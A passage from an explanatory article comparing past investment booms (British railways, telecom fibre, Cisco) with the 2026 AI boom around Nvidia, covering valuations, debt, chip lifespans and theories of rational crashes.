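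Railways eventually became as important as investors had imagined. Their revenue reached £109 million in 1905. If it grew steadily from 1852, it passed £60 million around 1890, almost four decades late. To an investor who wants 5% a year, £100 that arrives 37 years late is worth £16.

Historians disagree about whether investors were irrational. Odlyzko calls the railway mania a collective hallucination, because investors could have refuted it with public information and simple arithmetic. Others argue that dividends, growth and risk explain the share prices of the time. Either way, investors who correctly expected the technology to succeed lost money because they misjudged the timing.

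### Too much fibre

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow explosively. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They attribute both to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast.

The most influential estimate, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, was wrong from the start. It came from UUNET, a large network operator, and a US Commerce Department paper repeated it in April 1998, according to a message by Odlyzko that Mauch (2010) quoted on a mailing list. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. In *off-topic*, another message on the same mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network.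 The table compares the two growth rates.

| Traffic after | Doubling every year | Doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 13 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 158 times |
| 3 years | 8 times | about 2,000 times |

A company that believed the faster rate for three years would have expected about 250 times as much traffic as actually came, even though traffic doubled every year.

The American Prospect cites a *New York Times* figure of $35 billion spent in two years on 100 million miles of fibre, of which companies had put only 5% into use. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* gives the same percentage for June 2001 and describes a shortage of local connections that kept many potential customers from reaching the long-distance cables. The 5% somewhat exaggerates the waste, because extra strands cost little once a company has dug a trench.

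With so much spare capacity, carriers fought for customers. According to the Richmond Fed, they cut prices and spent more on marketing, which brought in more traffic but not enough revenue to cover running costs and repay their debts. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* puts those debts at $650 billion across the industry. Hundreds of companies failed, although the Los Angeles Times' *A Pause, Then Big Growth for Telecom* reports that telecom revenue had more than doubled in four years, a growth rate of almost 20% a year.

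Each bankruptcy made the next more likely. Suppose a carrier borrows $1 billion at 10% to build a network that costs $50 million a year to run. It needs $150 million a year before it repays any of the loan. If the carrier goes bankrupt and another company buys the network for $130 million, also borrowed at 10%, the new owner needs only $63 million a year. It can charge 58% less, and rivals that still owe the full cost of building their networks have to match its prices. The sale price is realistic. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that US companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004, according to Caslon.

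Equipment makers' shareholders lost more than the carriers' did. The Dallas Fed reported that from March 2000 to September 2001, an index of communications-equipment shares fell by 86%, or $793 billion, while an index of long-distance carriers fell by 65%, or $113 billion. Owning shares in the suppliers gave investors no protection once the carriers stopped buying equipment. Some suppliers, such as Lucent, had also lent their customers the money to buy it.

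### Cisco's rise and fall

Cisco, which makes the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, is the closest match to Nvidia. Cisco's annual report (2001) gives these figures in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year to July | Sales | Net income |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 1998 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| 1999 | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 18.9 | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 22.3 | −1.0 |

In late March 2000, Cisco became the most valuable company in the world, worth more than $550 billion. Analysts expected its sales to grow by over 35% a year for the next two years, according to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high*.

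The finance professor Jeremy Siegel had warned about such prices two weeks earlier. A table in his Wall Street Journal article *Big-Cap Tech Stocks* (2000) showed Cisco, then worth $452 billion, at 148 times its 1999 earnings, compared with 29 times for the S&P 500. At its peak, Cisco was worth about 206 times its net income for the fiscal year that ended that July. By the reverse calculation used earlier for Anthropic, Cisco's profit had to grow by 39% a year for ten years for a buyer at that price to earn 10% a year, assuming the shares ended at 20 times earnings. At Nvidia's record price in October 2026, about 25 times earnings, the required profit growth is about 12% a year.

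The gap between the two companies' valuations is much smaller when measured by sales. At their peaks, Cisco was priced at about 29 times its yearly sales and Nvidia at about 15 times. Nvidia looks cheap on earnings because it keeps over half of each dollar of sales as profit, while Cisco kept 14 cents. If Nvidia had also kept only 14 cents, its record price would have been about 110 times earnings.

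In November 2000, Cisco's orders were more than 70% higher than a year earlier, but by the following spring they were 30% lower than a year earlier. In its results for the quarter to April 2001, Cisco (2001) quoted its chief executive, John Chambers, as saying this might be "the fastest deceleration any company of our size has ever experienced". Sales fell from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion in a single quarter.

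Cisco's sales that quarter were only 4% lower than a year earlier, but its profit before special charges was 77% lower because it had been hiring and spending in expectation of further growth. It also wrote off $2.25 billion of unneeded parts. Parts had been scarce during the boom, so Cisco had stocked up and promised suppliers that it would buy more. After another $1.17 billion of restructuring costs and other special charges, it lost $2.69 billion for the quarter.

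Nvidia has made similar purchase commitments on a much larger scale, totaling $390 billion. Cisco's write-off was about 10% of its sales that fiscal year. The same share of Nvidia's sales over the past year would be $36 billion, less than half of its operating income last quarter. But Nvidia's commitments exceed its sales over the past year, so it could lose far more in a long slump.

By October 2002, Cisco was worth only about $60 billion (Estrada, 2026, *Critical infrastructure for the AI era*), although its profits had already recovered. In the quarter to January 2002, its sales were 29% lower than a year earlier, but it reported net income of $660 million (Cisco, 2002), or $2.6 billion at an annual rate, almost exactly what it had earned in the fiscal year of the peak. Shareholders lost nearly 90% mainly because investors were now willing to pay only about 23 times earnings instead of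 206.

Cisco's shares didn't close above their 2000 high until December 2025, when they reached $80.25 (Vlastelica and Reinicke, *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*, 2025). Its profit had quadrupled since 1999 (Slashdot, *Cisco Stock Hits New All-Time High*, 2025). The company was still worth about $250 billion less than at the peak because it had bought back many of its shares. Orders for AI equipment then helped lift the shares to a record $119.36 in May 2026.

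Nvidia's shareholders are less exposed to this kind of loss, because a price of 12 to 25 times earnings can't fall by 90% unless profit falls too. Their greater risk is a loss like Brontë's. She probably paid a moderate price relative to her shares' dividend, which then disappeared.

### Crashes that come from learning

A boom and crash can occur even if every buyer is rational. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, explain how this could happen when investors are still learning how useful a new technology is:

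1. At first only a few small companies use the technology. An investor who owns many other shares would lose little if it failed, so investors don't demand a high return for the risk.
2. Good results raise expected profits, and share prices rise.
3. More good results make it likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. A disappointment would then hurt most companies at once, and owning many different shares would no longer protect investors.
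4. Investors demand a higher return for this risk, and prices fall although profits are still growing.

Suppose a share will pay $5 next year, the payment will grow by 5% a year after that, and investors require a return of 8%. The share is worth $167. Good news then raises next year's payment to $6, but it also makes adoption so likely that investors require 10%. The share is now worth $120, 28% less than before the news.

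Pástor and Veronesi found patterns that fit their theory in US railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares up to 2002. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *The Greatest Bubble in History*, built a daily index of British railway shares from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence for the theory in that market.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, object to the theory itself. They show that its crash depends on the economy choosing whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. Their approximation for the share price is:

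log price ≈ *w* × log price if adoption never comes + (1 − *w*) × log price if it comes now

Here *w* is the fraction of the remaining time that investors expect to pass before adoption. Suppose a share of stock would be worth $200 without adoption and $100 with immediate adoption. If companies can adopt the technology only on a fixed date, a little good news shortly before that date can make adoption go from unlikely to likely. If *w* drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the price falls by 34%, before counting any rise in expected profits. If companies can adopt at any time, the same news might lower *w* only from 0.80 to 0.75. The price then falls by 3%, and higher expected profits can easily outweigh that.

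Under the theory, profits should also rise while share prices fall, but dot-com companies' profits fell along with their share prices. Gutierrez and Ready found that AI companies' profits and share prices rose together up to the end of 2025. The sell-off in autumn 2026 seems to fit the theory better, because Nvidia's share price halved while its profit grew. But the scandal at Nvidia and high interest rates may also explain the fall, and a single sell-off that partly reversed within weeks is weak evidence.

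Learning can also cause a crash in a simpler way, which fits the dot-com years better. Suppose investors require a 10% annual return from a share that will pay a $5 dividend next year, and they think the dividend is equally likely to grow by 3% or 7% a year after that. The share is worth $71 in the first case and $167 in the second, so a fair price is $119. If growth turns out to be 3%, the price falls by 40%, even though nobody made a mistake. Neither a crash in AI shares nor continued gains would therefore prove whether today's prices are fair.

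### Five booms compared

Figures for earnings multiples are from the peak of each boom.

| | Tulips | NFTs | Railways | Telecoms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income without resale | New bulbs | Usually none | Fares and freight charges | Charges for calls and data | Fees for models, rent for chips |
| Supplier profits | Unknown | Marketplace fees | Large for lawyers | Cisco, $2.7 billion in a year | Nvidia, $65 billion in a quarter |
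| Debt | Promises, mostly cancelled | Little recorded | Mostly individuals' own money | $650 billion | Over $305 billion of new bonds in 2026 |
| Life of the asset | Renewed by new bulbs | No fixed limit | Decades | Decades for cable ducts | About three to six years for chips |
| Price ÷ yearly earnings | Unknown | No earnings | About 24 (one railway's dividend) | About 206 (Cisco) | About 25 (Nvidia) |

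Customers are using the AI equipment, which is the clearest difference in AI's favour. In the telecom boom, most fibre lay idle and carriers were cutting prices, whereas the rent for an AI chip released in 2022 has risen by 40% in a year. A shortage of new equipment would be much weaker evidence, because Cisco also had trouble getting parts shortly before its orders collapsed. Anthropic's sales have grown far faster than internet traffic did, and investors can check its accounts but couldn't check UUNET's claim. The largest buyers of AI chips have other profitable businesses, unlike many of the telecom companies that failed.

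The main difference in the other direction is the short life of chips. If customers arrive three years late, a railway line that lasts 50 years has lost 6% of its useful life, but a chip that lasts five years has lost 60%. Old railways carried traffic for generations after their first investors had lost their money. Fibre did less well than people often assume. Much of the fibre laid around 2000 was probably never used, because better fibre came along, though companies pulled some of the new fibre through the old empty ducts. This is Odlyzko's impression in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023), which calls for better data. The buildings and power connections of an AI data centre could be reused like those ducts, but they make up only about a third of its cost.

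Because chips age quickly, a glut would shrink within a few years as owners retired old ones, so rental prices could recover sooner than they would for an asset that lasts decades. That would help companies that could still afford new chips, but not those that had borrowed to buy the old ones.

Relative to earnings, share prices for the whole US market are also close to their level in 2000 on one common measure. The Shiller ratio, which divides prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, was near 42 in mid-2026, compared with a dot-com peak of 44, according to ETF Trends. Prices were 21 times the next year's expected earnings, compared with 25 in 2000. The Shiller ratio makes shares look more expensive because it includes years when companies such as Nvidia earned far less, but the comparison with expected earnings is reliable only if the forecasts are right.

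### Booms that paid off

All four past booms in the table are famous because they ended badly, so comparing a new boom only with them will make it look doomed. Greenwood, Shleifer and You found 40 US industries whose shares had risen steeply, and 19 of them did not crash within two years. Wang and Chen call comparisons with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous", partly because AI companies earn their money differently.

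Britain also had a railway mania in the 1830s, about half as large relative to the economy as the one in the 1840s and just as speculative. Share prices collapsed then too, but within a few years the new lines were earning good money, and people concluded that the crash had come too early. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, presents the 1830s mania as a giant speculative boom that was profitable for investors.

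Investors in the 1840s remembered that the first railway boom had paid off. Railway revenue had grown about tenfold in roughly six years after it, so another tenfold increase seemed plausible, even though the railways were already a large industry. That precedent misled them, and investors who look only at Cisco could likewise be misled by a boom that didn't pay off.
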